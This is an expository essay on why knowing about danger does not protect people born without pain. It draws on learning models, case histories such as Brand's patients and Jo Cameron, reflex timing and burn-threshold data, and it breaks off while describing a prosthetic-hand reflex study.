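# Why knowing about danger does not replace pain

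## What pain does, and what a person without it has instead

Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually comes with injury, and most people act on it without having to think. A small number of people never feel physical pain because they have one of a group of rare inherited disorders called congenital insensitivity to pain. Others lose feeling later in life, for example through leprosy, diabetes or spinal cord damage. People in both groups can learn from parents, doctors and their own scars exactly which things will injure them, but many still keep getting burns, fractures and infected wounds.

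That is puzzling, because pain looks like a warning, and a thermometer or a parent can also warn that a pan is hot. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Evolution of Pain*, asks why pain evolved when reflexes can move a limb quickly without any suffering. Discover's *Why Does Pain Hurt?* describes one possible answer, based on the biology of costly signals. A peacock's tail is a trustworthy sign of quality because it takes so much energy to grow. On this view, the burden of pain similarly makes the choice of action reliable when things go wrong, and a warning that imposed no burden would be easy to ignore. This theory addresses why pain hurts, but it leaves open which of pain's functions a person who understands the danger cannot perform by other means. *The value of consciousness* points out that a creature can follow good and bad feelings with "no inherent understanding" of how doing so helps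 it survive, whereas people without pain have the understanding but lack the feeling.

### Pain, nociception and knowledge

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). A person can feel pain without having any tissue damage.

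The same notes distinguish pain from nociception, which is the detection of actual or threatened tissue damage by specialised nerve fibres. Either can occur without the other. *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives phantom limb pain as an example of pain without nociception, and describes nociception that works below awareness, for instance by triggering small changes of posture that protect against injury. Both differ from explicit knowledge, which is knowledge of a danger that a person can put into words, such as "hot oil burns".

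In congenital insensitivity to pain, the fault is usually in the nerves that detect damage. Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe several genetic forms in *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*. Faults in the gene NTRK1 stop the thin fibres that carry pain and temperature from surviving development, and also leave the person unable to sweat. Faults in the gene SCN9A leave the nerves without a working sodium channel they need to fire in response to harm. Touch and the sense of where one's limbs are remain largely intact, and temperature sense often does too, depending on the gene. According to MedlinePlus' patient reference page *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, people with the SCN9A form can tell hot from cold and sharp from dull, but cannot feel that a drink is burning their tongue.

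Nobody has a good count of these people. MedlinePlus, on a page last updated in 2012, put the number of reported cases at about 20. Mckenzie and colleagues cite a single centre that followed 35 patients with the NTRK1 form, who had 358 procedures under anaesthesia between them. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an estimate of one in 25,000. That would mean thousands of affected births a year worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of the condition as extremely rare.

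Acquired sensory loss is far more common. *Identification of founder and novel mutations that cause congenital insensitivity to pain* lists diabetes, stroke, tumours and infections among its causes. The loss may affect only the feet, for example, or everything below a spinal injury. People with acquired loss have also felt ordinary pain for years, which affects what they can be expected to avoid.

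### Four jobs

Pain and the nociception beneath it do at least four things for a person who has them.

Pain interrupts what a person is doing. When a hand meets a hot pan, a spinal reflex starts pulling it away before the person could have decided to move. Morrison, Perini and Dunham (2013), in *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, note that heat-sensing nociceptors begin to fire at around 38 to 42°C, while the proteins in skin start to break down at about 45°C. This gives a safety margin of a few degrees, but it also causes many false alarms. Strictly speaking, nociception does this rather than pain, since the reflex needs no felt pain.

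Pain also seizes attention, an effect psychologists call its interruptive function. *Pain, decisions, and actions* reviews experiments in which volunteers were slower and less accurate at mental tasks during painful stimulation. One such task is the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The usual explanation is that attention has a limited capacity and pain involuntarily takes up some of it. This impairs performance in a laboratory, but it also means that a cook who is deep in conversation does not have to remember to monitor her hands.

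Third, pain teaches avoidance. A burn makes a person less likely to touch the pan next time. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) traces how researchers came to model this learning with the same mathematics they use for learning from reward.

Pain also lasts while tissue heals. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, built a small model of this lasting pain. The brain cannot inspect a sprained ankle directly, so it holds a probability, *b*, that the ankle is still injured, and they equate lasting pain with that belief. In the model, activity scores −400 if the ankle is injured and +100 if it is sound, while rest scores +100 if it is injured and −100 if it is sound. The expected score is then 100 − 500*b* for activity and 200*b* − 100 for rest, so with these numbers rest is the better choice when *b* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. The simulated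 person can also test the ankle first, much as people put a little weight on a sprain. Testing scores −4 if the ankle is injured. When Mahajan and colleagues changed that score to −16, the simulated person stopped testing and kept believing the ankle was injured after it had healed, which they suggest is one route to chronic pain.

The scores are assumptions and the model uses no patient data, but it helps show what a person without pain has to do after a fracture. The doctor supplies *b* once, in words, and the patient then has to recall it at every step for six weeks, even though the leg feels fine.

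Instead of doing these four jobs, explicit knowledge lets a person anticipate danger. Someone who knows that stoves burn can keep away from them. But once his hand is on a hot stove, this knowledge does not pull it away, or make him look if he is looking elsewhere.

### A learning rule, with and without pain

The third job can be worked through with numbers. Let V be the value a person has learned to expect from some action, such as touching a hot pan, and let r be how good or bad the outcome actually was. After each touch,

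V becomes V + a(r − V).

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The learning rate, a, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the gap each experience closes. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) gives a fuller version that adds the value of whatever the action leads to next. The simpler version above is a standard rule from the study of animal learning, and engineers train some AI systems with related rules, using a negative score in place of pain.

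Suppose a is 0.5, a burn scores r = −10, and the person starts with no opinion, so V = 0. The first burn takes V to 0 + 0.5(−10 − 0) = −5. The second takes it to −5 + 0.5(−10 + 5) = −7.5, and the third to −8.75, most of the way to −10.

Mahajan and Seymour describe a common formula in which the chance of an action rises with its value, and a setting called the temperature determines how steeply. If the alternative is to leave the pan alone, at a value of 0, and the temperature is 2.5, the chance of touching the pan falls, without any reasoning, from 50 percent before any burn to about 12 percent after the first, 5 percent after the second and 3 percent after the third.

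For a person who feels no pain, r is 0. Then V becomes 0 + 0.5(0 − 0) = 0 and stays at 0 no matter how many times the person is burned. The chance of touching the pan stays at 50 percent.

Drinking tea that is too hot is pleasant if it does not hurt, so r could even be above 0, and the person would learn to like it. The injury eventually leads to dressings and hospital visits, but those come hours or days later, after many other actions, and the simple rule cannot connect them to the tea.

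A stated rule, meaning a verbal prohibition or instruction, must therefore affect the choice in another way. It may set the starting value. *Developmental Changes in Learning* gives the example of a child who does not have to burn a hand on the stove because a verbal warning is usually enough, and modellers can represent that warning as a value in place before the first trial. If the warning sets V at −10 and the child then touches the stove and feels nothing, V goes to −5, then to −2.5 after a second painless contact and −1.25 after a third. An ordinary child's first accident confirms the warning, whereas each accident gives a child without pain evidence against it. The same decay should affect an adult who learned about stoves the usual way and then lost feeling in the hands. Some modellers add a term that lets an instruction go on biasing what a person learns from later outcomes, and a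 similar term for warnings would slow the decay.

The other possibility is planning. Mahajan and Seymour distinguish the kind of learning just described from methods in which the learner holds a model of the world and works out the consequences of an action before taking it. Psychologists draw a similar line between habit and goal-directed behaviour. A planner can use a warning at once, without being burned, because "this pan will damage my skin" is the sort of fact a model of the world contains. But the planner has to work out what to do each time, while someone with a V of −8.75 already has the answer stored. The planner must recognise the thing in front of them as a case of the danger, remember the warning before contact, know roughly how close the harm is, and weigh it against whatever they were trying to do.

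### Six explanations

If people without pain have only planning left to protect them, that planning could fail at several points, which lead to six possible explanations for why people who know the danger still get hurt.

The most ordinary reason that knowing about danger does not replace pain is the effort of watching for it. To match what pain does automatically, a person would have to look over their hands and feet, test bathwater, empty grit from their shoes and shift position in every chair, all day. At some point a sensible person stops, because they have other things to do. Even a person who intends to keep watching can have attentional lapses, which are brief failures to attend to a task. A cook who means to keep an eye on her sleeve may stop paying attention to it for four seconds.

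A person might also notice and understand the danger but not treat it as pressing. In that case, they lack affective urgency, the felt pressure to act now that comes with pain or fear. Or they might react as promptly as anyone could and still be too late because they lack a reflex.

The remaining two concern what the person knows. Avoidance learned in one situation normally spreads to others, which psychologists call generalisation, but a rule learned in words may spread less well. Someone warned about hot stoves may not think of a car bonnet in August. Finally, even a person who pays attention to a sound rule may be unable to tell how close the tissue is to damage. Advice not to walk too far on a foot is of little use to someone who can't tell when to stop.

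Each of these predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Prediction that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Cost of watching | The person skips checks on purpose, and skips more of them as each check takes more time or effort |
| Attentional lapses | The person means to check and misses moments anyway; a plain reminder, with no information about the body, prevents most injuries |
| Missing affective urgency | The person notices and understands an accurate painless alarm and carries on; an unpleasant alarm with the same information works |
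| Missing reflexes | Injuries cluster in contacts that do harm faster than anyone can decide to move; slow harm is no more common than in other people |
| Failure to generalise | The person stays safe in the situations the warning named and gets hurt in similar ones that it did not name |
| Missing information | A painless gauge of how close the tissue is to damage brings injuries down to the ordinary level |

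More than one of these explanations could be true of the same person, and the answer may differ between a burn, which takes a moment, and a pressure sore, which takes hours. The explanations are also hard to test separately, because most things that supply one missing part also supply another. A gauge that beeps gives a reminder as well as information, and an unpleasant alarm captures attention as well as adding urgency. Rodríguez-Blanque and colleagues mention a device from 2019 that alerts people with congenital insensitivity to pain when the temperature around them is extreme. This comes close to a test of the missing-information explanation, but they found no later work on the device.

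## People born without pain who were taught the dangers

Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy in India and later at the US national leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, spent years teaching people who felt no pain to protect themselves. Most of his patients had lost feeling through disease, but a few had never felt pain. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993), his memoir with Philip Yancey, describes two of these few, a small child called Tanya and a man called James. It also tells the story of Jane, a student in Montreal without pain whom other doctors treated.

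### Tanya, Jane and James

Tanya was four when her mother brought her to Carville. She had a dislocated ankle and infected ulcers on both soles, deep enough to show bone. She looked slightly bored while Brand probed them. Her mother had first noticed something wrong when Tanya was about 18 months old and bit off the tip of a finger, then played with the blood. Her parents spent months trying to persuade her to stop biting her fingers. She laughed when they spanked her, and she learned that they would give her what she wanted if she lifted a finger to her teeth.

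Brand thought that a burn or a bite gave Tanya a tingling feeling, which she rather enjoyed, especially when the adults around her reacted dramatically. In the learning rule above, r was probably greater than zero, so each bite made the next one more likely. Parents usually make r negative by spanking, but that also depends on pain.

These early injuries reveal little about whether knowledge can replace pain, because a toddler can hardly follow a rule about protecting her fingers. Tanya's later injuries are more informative. By eleven she was living in an institution and had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Brand blamed her refusal to wear proper shoes and the strain she put on her joints by never limping or shifting her weight. By then she had presumably heard many times why she needed the shoes. If she understood the reason and refused them anyway, the best explanation is that the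 danger did not feel urgent to her. But Brand does not record what she understood, and children refuse shoes for many reasons.

Brand never met Jane, but on a visit to McGill University in Montreal he saw specimens from her autopsy and heard her history from a neurologist, Dr McNaughton. McNaughton called her "our prize patient" because she was usually so careful. She had just turned twenty when her car slid off an icy road into a ditch. When the wheels spun, she got out and tried to lift the car to push a mat under a tyre. She heard a crack and lost strength. After freeing the car she drove straight to her doctors, and an X-ray showed that she had broken her spine.

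Some of what Jane knew helped her, since she took the crack seriously although nothing hurt and went to have it checked at once. But while she was lifting, she had no way to tell how much strain her back was under. Most people would feel growing discomfort in their back as the load increased. Jane could not work out from a general rule about heavy objects how much her back could take that day, so the missing-information explanation fits well. McNaughton thought she had panicked, which points to a lapse as well.

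Jane's doctors put her in a plaster cast. Brand explains that the condition often interferes with sweating, and after a few weeks Jane became so hot that she tore the cast off with her bare hands, injuring her fingers. Her spine healed badly, with a false joint between two vertebrae. One day, when she bent over, the joint slipped and severed her spinal cord. She spent her last few months paralysed and died of a urinary infection that she couldn't feel.

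Jane had the information she needed when she tore off the cast. Her doctors had seen the fracture on an X-ray and had presumably told her about it. In the model by Mahajan and colleagues, her belief *b* that she was still injured should have been close to 1. However, the heat was unpleasant, and she felt no pain from the fracture. A person whose back hurt would have had a strong reason to keep still, whereas Jane had only the memory of what her doctors had told her. She seems to have lacked urgency here, whereas in her lifting accident she seems to have lacked information.

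Brand went back to Carville and used Jane's story to warn his own patients who could not feel pain. He told them to "never let up" and to think all day about ways they might be hurting themselves. Not long afterwards he found James, who had been born without pain and had already lost parts of both legs, sitting astride a hot car engine on his stumps. James was leaning his full weight on a sharp-edged wrench to loosen a nut. Brand concluded that his teaching had failed, and wrote that he had never found a way to convey to people who feel no pain what a healthy pain system teaches.

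James's case comes closest to testing whether teaching works, because an expert had recently warned him and he had his own amputations to remind him. But Brand had told him to think about everything, so James still had to recognise each danger himself while he was busy with something else. He may have been concentrating on the nut, he may have noticed the heat and decided that the job was worth it, or he may never have thought that the warning applied to engines. James's own explanation could have narrowed this down, but Brand does not report one, or say whether the engine burned him.

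### How far to trust the memoir

Brand had an incentive to report that his teaching worked, so his admission that it didn't is fairly credible. The memoir is weak evidence in other ways. Brand was campaigning to improve the reputation of pain, and he calls Tanya "a human metaphor". He reconstructs long conversations years later, and his account of Jane is second-hand.

Brand also met his painless patients because they were badly injured. Three were at Carville when he arrived, all misdiagnosed with leprosy because of their deformities. Whenever he first visited a leprosy hospital, he asked to see the most deformed young patients, and typically found that they had congenital insensitivity to pain. People whom teaching had kept uninjured would have had no reason to be there. His cases can therefore show that teaching sometimes fails, but not how often. Nor did he count injuries before and after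 his warnings, or report how many days James had been careful before the day of the engine.

Jane's story can be partly checked. A McGill University thesis that opens with an *Introductory Review of Literature on the Nature of Pain* describes a 22-year-old student who had never felt pain. She was studied in 1948 and examined by the neurologist F.L. McNaughton. In *The Case of Miss C., the Woman Who Felt No Pain*, Melzack and Wall (1982) describe a McGill student with the same history, including a childhood burn from kneeling on a radiator to look out of the window. She is almost certainly the same woman, and she died at 29 of massive infections.

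Miss C. could also be Brand's Jane, since the university and the neurologist's surname match and the condition is so rare. But Jane died at twenty. Miss C.'s surgeon also attributed her spinal damage to joints unprotected by pain, while Brand describes a single dramatic break. Either McNaughton knew two such students or the memoir has some important facts wrong, so the details of the car accident should not carry much weight.

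### Patients who could understand the warnings

Teaching may also have failed because some patients had a learning difficulty, since some forms of the condition affect the mind as well as the nerves. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) reports that most people with the NTRK1 form have an intellectual disability, and that all of them are less able than their unaffected relatives. Behaviour problems are also most common in this form. People with faults in SCN9A or the gene PRDM12 usually have normal intellect. Scientists published the link to NTRK1 in 1996, three years after Brand's memoir, so readers can't know which form Tanya or James had.

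The fairest test of teaching is therefore in people of normal intelligence. Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in a paper on new SCN9A mutations, describe a British girl who began biting her fingers at six months, while teething. By the age of five her family had "taught and reasoned with" her until she stopped. The sight of blood also upset her, although her injuries did not hurt. In her case, teaching worked against a danger that she could see and caused herself, but it did not help when she broke a bone in her foot at four. Because she showed no pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks.

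The same paper describes three sisters from an Israeli Bedouin family, also of normal intelligence, who had burns, fractures and amputated toes. Their cases show that serious injuries can occur without low intelligence. But two of the girls were only five and three, and the paper does not describe what their parents had taught them.

Some people born without pain can feel that food is hot but not that it is too hot, so the rule "don't eat food that is too hot" is hard for them to follow. Zhang, Malik Sharif and colleagues (2016) studied five people of normal intellect with the PRDM12 form. Like people with the SCN9A form, they could feel large differences in temperature but could not tell when food was hot enough to harm them. Tourne and Lawler (2022), in *The suffering of those who cannot feel pain*, report that two French sisters aged 12 and 13 have the same difficulty in the shower.

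The student in the McGill thesis had an IQ of 128, although her weaker memory score suggested poor control of attention. In one experiment, the researcher shone a heat lamp on a small patch of her forearm and asked her to describe the sensation. It became warmer and pricklier for about 21 seconds, then faded, and at 45 seconds she reported feeling nothing. When the researcher and other observers tried the same thing, extreme pain made them pull away within 12 to 15 seconds. The student had a large blister on each arm where the lamp had been.

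Her sensation weakened as the damage got worse, so if she had relied on it, she would have concluded that the danger had passed. This strongly supports the missing-information explanation, though not all the information was missing. In another test, which used brief flashes of heat, she learned to report when warmth turned into a prickle. This happened at an average lamp setting of 295 watts, compared with a pain threshold of 263 watts for 17 other people. The researcher doubted that she and the others were judging the same thing. If they were, she had a usable early cue for heat that wasn't unpleasant, and a rule to pull away at the first prickle, which nobody tried teaching her, might have protected her.

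People with normal intellect can still have other difficulties. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* (Boughalem, Ciorna-Monferrato and colleagues, 2024) describes three relatives with the same deletion in SCN9A. A seven-year-old boy and his mother's cousin had behavioural problems, injured themselves and had fractures. The boy's aunt had damaged joints, but no fractures or self-injury. All three lacked pain, so its absence alone can't explain these differences. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a young woman with the SCN9A form, autistic traits and a personality disorder who deliberately scalded herself severely in hospital. Because the harm was intentional, her case is poor evidence about forgotten or misunderstood warnings, but it does show that lack of pain removes a deterrent. Rangith recommends restricting access to hazards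 and scheduling body checks instead of waiting for signs of distress.

### What adults use in place of pain

Some adults without pain do much better than Brand's patients. The McGill student was repeatedly in hospital as a child, but she was not admitted between the ages of about nine and 17. By 22 she was seriously injuring herself much less often, and she thought this was because her sensitivity to pain was returning. The researcher's tests showed no sign of that, and the thesis attributes the improvement to more adult behaviour and to her learning to use other cues. For instance, she checked her feet for shell cuts after a day at the beach.

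This is good evidence that knowledge and habit can provide some of the protection that pain provides. The researcher concluded that pain did not seem "absolutely indispensable" as a warning, but described her condition in the same passage as potentially fatal. She still had frequent frostbite, and a sunburn on her legs became infected because she had not noticed it. If she was Miss C., her improved habits did not prevent her death.

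Routines work best when the danger comes at a known time. Dearborn (1932) described Edward Gibson, a vaudeville performer billed as the Human Pincushion, who invited audience members to push pins into him, often fifty or sixty in one performance. He barred them from his abdomen and groin and always made sure the pins were sterile, and he never had a serious infection. Gibson knew before every show when and how he would be injured, so he could prepare once and then stop thinking about it, whereas the danger from James's engine had no set time.

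Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, is the best-known adult living with little or no pain and the strongest counter-example to the idea that life without pain must end early. Her mutations affect the genes FAAH and FAAH-OUT, not the genes involved in the classic forms, and she feels barely any pain rather than none. According to Smithsonian Magazine, she did not realise she was unusual until she was 65. Nobody had taught her to compensate for a missing sense, yet she was 75 when STV News told her story in *Woman who feels no pain*.

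Jo Cameron sometimes leans on her hot stove and notices only when she smells burning flesh. *Woman Feels No Pain, Thanks to Her Genes* (HealthDay, 2019) quotes her telling The Guardian that, as a vegan, she finds the smell "pretty obvious". Smell can only stop a burn from getting deeper, because there is nothing to smell until the skin has started to burn. It would also be no use to most people with the SCN9A form of painlessness, who cannot smell at all. Cameron may have done well more because of how she heals. The medical report on her, quoted by ABC, describes numerous burns and cuts that healed quickly and left little or no scar. Neither smell nor quick healing protected her hip, which had degenerated badly before she knew about it.

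Other people can also notice what a painless person misses. Cameron broke an arm while roller-skating as a child and, according to Haseltine's *No Pain, FAAH-OUT*, had no idea until her mother saw it hanging strangely. Schon and colleagues recommend that parents check a child every day for unrecognised injuries, and that families talk to adults who have the condition. Time reported an older case in which doctors told the mother of a painless baby called Beverly to watch her constantly. Brand told his patients to do roughly the same for themselves. Such help tends to come after the damage. Tanya's mother, for example, checked Tanya's feet every evening and often found a new wound.

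Brand describes a patient named Pedro who had lost feeling to leprosy, unlike the others in this section, who were born without it. Pedro still had one sensitive spot on his left palm, about the size of a nickel, and he used it to test a cup of coffee before picking it up. The hand had stayed free of damage for fifteen years. He needed to know that cups can be hot and to make a habit of testing them, but he also relied on the spot to feel whether a particular cup was hot. His case doesn't show whether the spot protected him because it gave him information or because a hot cup felt unpleasant there.

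## A hand on a hot surface: reflexes against deliberate correction

The sensitive spot on Pedro's palm protected him only when he remembered to test the cup before picking it up. Once a hand is on a hot object, it has to come off quickly to avoid a burn. If the nerves that detect damage do not work, nothing triggers the withdrawal reflex, so the person has to notice the heat in some other way, decide to move and then move. According to the missing-reflex explanation, this takes too long. Comparing measured reaction times with burn times can test this.

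### How the reflex works

When hot metal touches a fingertip, heat spreads through the outer skin to the endings of the pain fibres, which turn it into nerve impulses. These travel up the arm to the dorsal horn, the back part of the spinal cord, where relay neurons pass the signal to the motor neurons that bend the arm. The signal also goes on to the brain, which can hold the reflex back, so a person can carry a hot dish to the table without dropping it.

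Morrison and colleagues describe evidence that the relay neurons are arranged by the muscles they drive rather than by the patches of skin they serve. Experiments on rats and cats suggest that touch helps tune this circuit. Muscles twitch during sleep, and the resulting touch signals seem to adjust the circuit according to how well each muscle lifts the skin off the surface beneath it.

Most pain signals from the skin travel along Aδ fibres, which have a thin insulating sheath and are fairly fast, or C fibres, which have no sheath and are slow. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, timed both in healthy volunteers. They heated a spot on the back of the hand with a laser, tracked the skin's temperature with an infrared camera, and asked each person to take the hand away as soon as it hurt.

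The difficulty was to separate the time the skin took to heat up from the time the person took to react. Under a steady beam, skin warms with the square root of time, so its temperature is T₀ + a√t, where T₀ is the starting temperature and a depends on the beam's power. The skin therefore takes (P − T₀)²/a² seconds to reach the pain threshold P. If the person then moves after a fixed delay L,

reaction time = L + (P − T₀)²/a².

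A stronger beam shrinks the second term. Plaghki and colleagues plotted reaction times against 1/a² and extended the line to the point where heating would be instantaneous, which left only L. For the fast fibres of one 24-year-old man, the line was 0.247 + 221/a², so his delay was 247 milliseconds (ms). The square root of 221 is about 14.9, so his threshold was 14.9 degrees above his starting skin temperature of 30.9°C, or about 45.8°C.

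Across nine volunteers, pain from the fast fibres began at 44.9°C on average, and the hand moved 305 ms later. Pain from the slow fibres began at only 41.9°C, but the hand took 1,018 ms to move. By comparing sites nearer to and farther from the spinal cord, Plaghki and colleagues estimated that the fast fibres conduct at 13.0 metres per second and the slow ones at 0.8. At those speeds, a signal would take 77 ms to travel a metre in a fast fibre and 1,250 ms in a slow one. The slow signal in the experiment took less time because an arm is a little shorter than a metre. Hot metal sets off the fast fibres, while gradual heating, such as strong sun on the skin, sets off the slow ones first, at a temperature low enough to leave time to move.

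### The two parts of the reflex

Those volunteers chose to move, so 305 ms is the time a deliberate response to pain takes. The reflex is quicker. Researchers usually measure it by giving an electric shock to the foot and recording the electrical activity of a leg muscle, which shows an early burst, called RII, and a later one, called RIII. Researchers traditionally thought that touch fibres caused the early burst and pain fibres the later one, so many discarded the early responses.

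Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023), in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, went back to recordings that their group had treated in this way. The recordings came from 20 women with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, and 20 healthy women, ten of whom the team recruited later because some of the original data were missing. Each woman had rated the intensity of every shock from 0 to 10. Of the 382 reflexes that came with pain, 190 fell in the early window, 50 to 90 ms after the shock, and 192 came between 90 and 150 ms. Nearly nine in ten recordings had only one burst, so the team could compare the two kinds. The women rated shocks that produced an early burst as just as painful as those that produced a late one.

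Thorell and colleagues concluded that the early part of the reflex also responds to harm. They may be right, but the women's pain ratings are not enough to show it. A shock to the skin excites touch fibres and pain fibres together, and each woman rated the whole shock, so touch fibres could have caused the early burst while pain fibres caused the pain. In the healthy women, 58 of 224 reflexes came without pain, typically 82 ms after the shock, within the early window. Better evidence comes from a 1978 experiment they cite, in which a withdrawal reflex persisted after anaesthetic had blocked the thin fibres. Thorell's group had also recently found pain fibres in human skin that conduct as fast as touch fibres, but it is not yet known whether those fibres drive the early burst.

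Thorell and colleagues cite estimated speeds of 49.0 metres per second for the early burst and 18.5 for the later one. Over a metre, these speeds give travel times of about 20 and 54 ms, so the early burst arrives about 34 ms sooner, which makes little difference for a burn.

### Two timelines

These measurements give a rough timeline for a hand on hot metal. Heat first has to reach the nerve endings, which lie near the bottom of the skin's outer layer. Yen, Colella and colleagues (2020), in *Contact Burn Injuries Part I*, modelled that layer as 0.08 mm thick. The time heat takes to cross a layer is roughly the square of the layer's thickness divided by its thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through a material. Their figures for skin give about 120 ms. Metal much hotter than the pain threshold would trigger the endings sooner. Plaghki and colleagues treat the next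 step, turning heat into nerve impulses, as too brief to matter.

A shock triggers the nerves without first heating the skin, so the shock experiments time only the signal's trip to the spinal cord, the delay there and the trip back to the muscle. Measured to the later burst of muscle activity, this takes 90 to 150 ms. The trip to the spinal cord takes about 54 ms, which leaves 36 to 96 ms for the delay and the return trip. Muscle activity starts slightly before movement, so the timeline below assumes another 100 ms for the hand to come clear of the surface.

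The second timeline is for someone who can feel warmth but not pain, like people with the SCN9A form of painlessness. Plaghki and colleagues repeated their experiment and asked the volunteers to move as soon as they felt warmth. The volunteers moved their hands 526 ms after the skin reached the threshold for warmth.

| Stage | Reflex | Deliberate response to warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Heat reaches the nerve endings | about 120 ms | under 120 ms |
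| Signal travels to the spinal cord | about 54 ms | included in the 526 ms below |
| Relay, return signal and start of muscle activity | 36 to 96 ms | included in the 526 ms below |
| Decision and movement | about 100 ms (assumed) | 526 ms |
| Total | 310 to 370 ms | 530 to 650 ms |

The person without pain is slower by a surprisingly small amount, about a quarter of a second. But the second timeline is close to a best case, because the volunteers were sitting in a laboratory, waiting for one sensation, and had been told to move when they felt it. A cook is busy with something else and has no such instruction.

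Warmth is also a poor signal to act on. The volunteers noticed it when their skin had warmed by about 2.7 degrees, whatever its starting temperature, so a cold hand feels warmth at a lower temperature than a warm one. Their pain thresholds did not shift this way with ordinary differences in skin temperature, although heating the whole back of the hand to about 39°C raised them by around 4 degrees. Average skin felt warm at 34.0°C, which is harmless. Someone who let go at the first hint of warmth couldn't hold a cup of tea, while someone who held on would need another way to judge how hot the object was.

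Sight is no quicker unless the person is looking at the hand, and smell comes too late, as it did when Jo Cameron burned herself. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2004), a draft of the international standard on hot surfaces, sets 0.5 seconds as the shortest contact time to assume when a healthy adult touches something hot by accident. ISO based this on human reaction times, with a margin for safety. Because the figure is for people who feel pain, designers should allow at least as long for people who do not.

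### How fast skin burns

Most burn limits are still based on *Studies of Thermal Injury* (1947), in which Moritz and Henriques exposed the skin of pigs and human volunteers to hot water for different lengths of time. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* summarises their results for adults. Water at 60°C causes a second-degree burn, the kind that blisters, in 3 seconds and a third-degree burn in 5. At 55°C a deep second-degree burn takes 20 to 30 seconds, and at 49°C a second-degree burn takes 9 minutes. Children burn faster. ISO considers the limits for bare metal suitable for water too, so the water figures are a fair guide to bare metal that stays hot.

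Henriques fitted a formula from chemistry to the measurements. Damage builds up at a rate of A × e^(−E/RT) per second, where T is skin temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant, and A and E are the fitted constants. According to *Damage integral and other predictive formulas for nonisothermal heating during laser exposure*, a damage total of 1 corresponds to complete death of the tissue at the base of the outer skin layer. *A Dosimetric Reappraisal of the Photobiomodulation Literature Assessing Animal Safety and Phototoxicity* (2026) still treats his constants as the standard reference. With those constants, skin held at 55°C reaches 1 after about 21 seconds, close to what Moritz and Henriques observed.

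A later, simpler method converts any exposure into equivalent minutes at 43°C. Above that temperature, each extra degree doubles the rate of damage, so one minute at T degrees counts as 2^(T − 43) minutes. Yen and colleagues set the burn limit at 600 equivalent minutes. At 49°C each minute counts as 2⁶, or 64, so a burn takes 600/64 = 9.4 minutes, close to the 9 minutes from 1947. At 60°C each minute counts as 131,072, so a burn would take 0.27 seconds. The observed time was 3 seconds because the rule applies to the living layer below the surface, which takes time to heat up.

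The same rule helps to explain why pain usually arrives in time. In the model, pain without injury begins below 1 equivalent minute, and blisters appear at around 300. At 49°C, pain would begin in under a second and blisters would appear after nearly five minutes, which leaves plenty of time to feel the pain, look for the cause and let go. If the living layer reaches 60°C, however, the blister follows the pain by only about 0.14 seconds. The reflex needs 0.09 to 0.15 seconds just to start the muscle, so at around this temperature even a healthy reflex comes too late.

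Yen and colleagues also modelled objects that start at 80°C and cool as they heat the skin. In the model, aluminium 5 mm thick burned the skin immediately. Aluminium 1 mm thick holds less heat and took one second, while plastic 5 mm thick took about 70 seconds. Plastic 1 mm thick never caused a burn. The team had wearable electronics in mind, where a looser limit would be convenient, and some of them worked for Facebook. But they checked the model against human burn data from 1947 and 1959, and they assumed perfect contact between skin and object, so the model often predicts burns sooner than they would happen.

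The table below sets these burn times against the two timelines and against a person without pain who is looking elsewhere for five seconds.

| Hot object | Time to a burn | Reflex, about 0.3 s | No pain, waiting for warmth, about 0.6 s | No pain, attention elsewhere for 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water at 49°C | 9 minutes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Water at 55°C | 20 to 30 s | Safe | Safe | Safe |
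| Water at 60°C | 3 s | Safe | Safe | Burned |
| Aluminium, 1 mm thick, starting at 80°C | 1 s | Safe | Safe, narrowly | Burned |
| Aluminium, 5 mm thick, starting at 80°C | Immediate | Burned | Burned | Burned |

The two middle columns give the same result in every row. A reflex can change the outcome only when a burn takes between about 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to form, and few everyday contacts fall in that range. Attention changes the outcome over a much wider range. Without pain, a person at the stove loses a little reflex speed, but mainly loses the certainty of noticing the contact within the first second.

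The burn data are also weakest in this narrow gap. The shortest exposures that *Damage integral and other predictive formulas* attributes to the 1947 work lasted 3 seconds, and ISO acknowledges that its limits for half-second contacts are extrapolated. CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a European guide for manufacturers, gives a range of temperatures for each contact time within which the skin may or may not burn. The gap could therefore sit a few degrees higher or lower than the models predict, but it would have to be far wider to change the conclusion.

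### A prosthetic hand with a reflex

In *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) added an artificial reflex to a painless alarm and measured how much the reflex helped. They wanted to protect artificial hands, whose delicate sensors can overheat without the wearer knowing. They tested four people with ordinary arms and two men in their sixties who had lost a forearm.

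The participants used electrical signals from their own muscles to open and close a motorised hand fixed to a table. They gripped a brass tube of water with it while earmuffs and an eye mask blocked useful sounds and sights. Electrodes on the skin produced a buzzing feeling that grew with the force of the grip. If the software predicted that the temperature would rise above 60°C, the buzz changed to a painless tingle. The sensor needed six seconds to settle, so the software based its prediction on the first 0.75 seconds of the signal.

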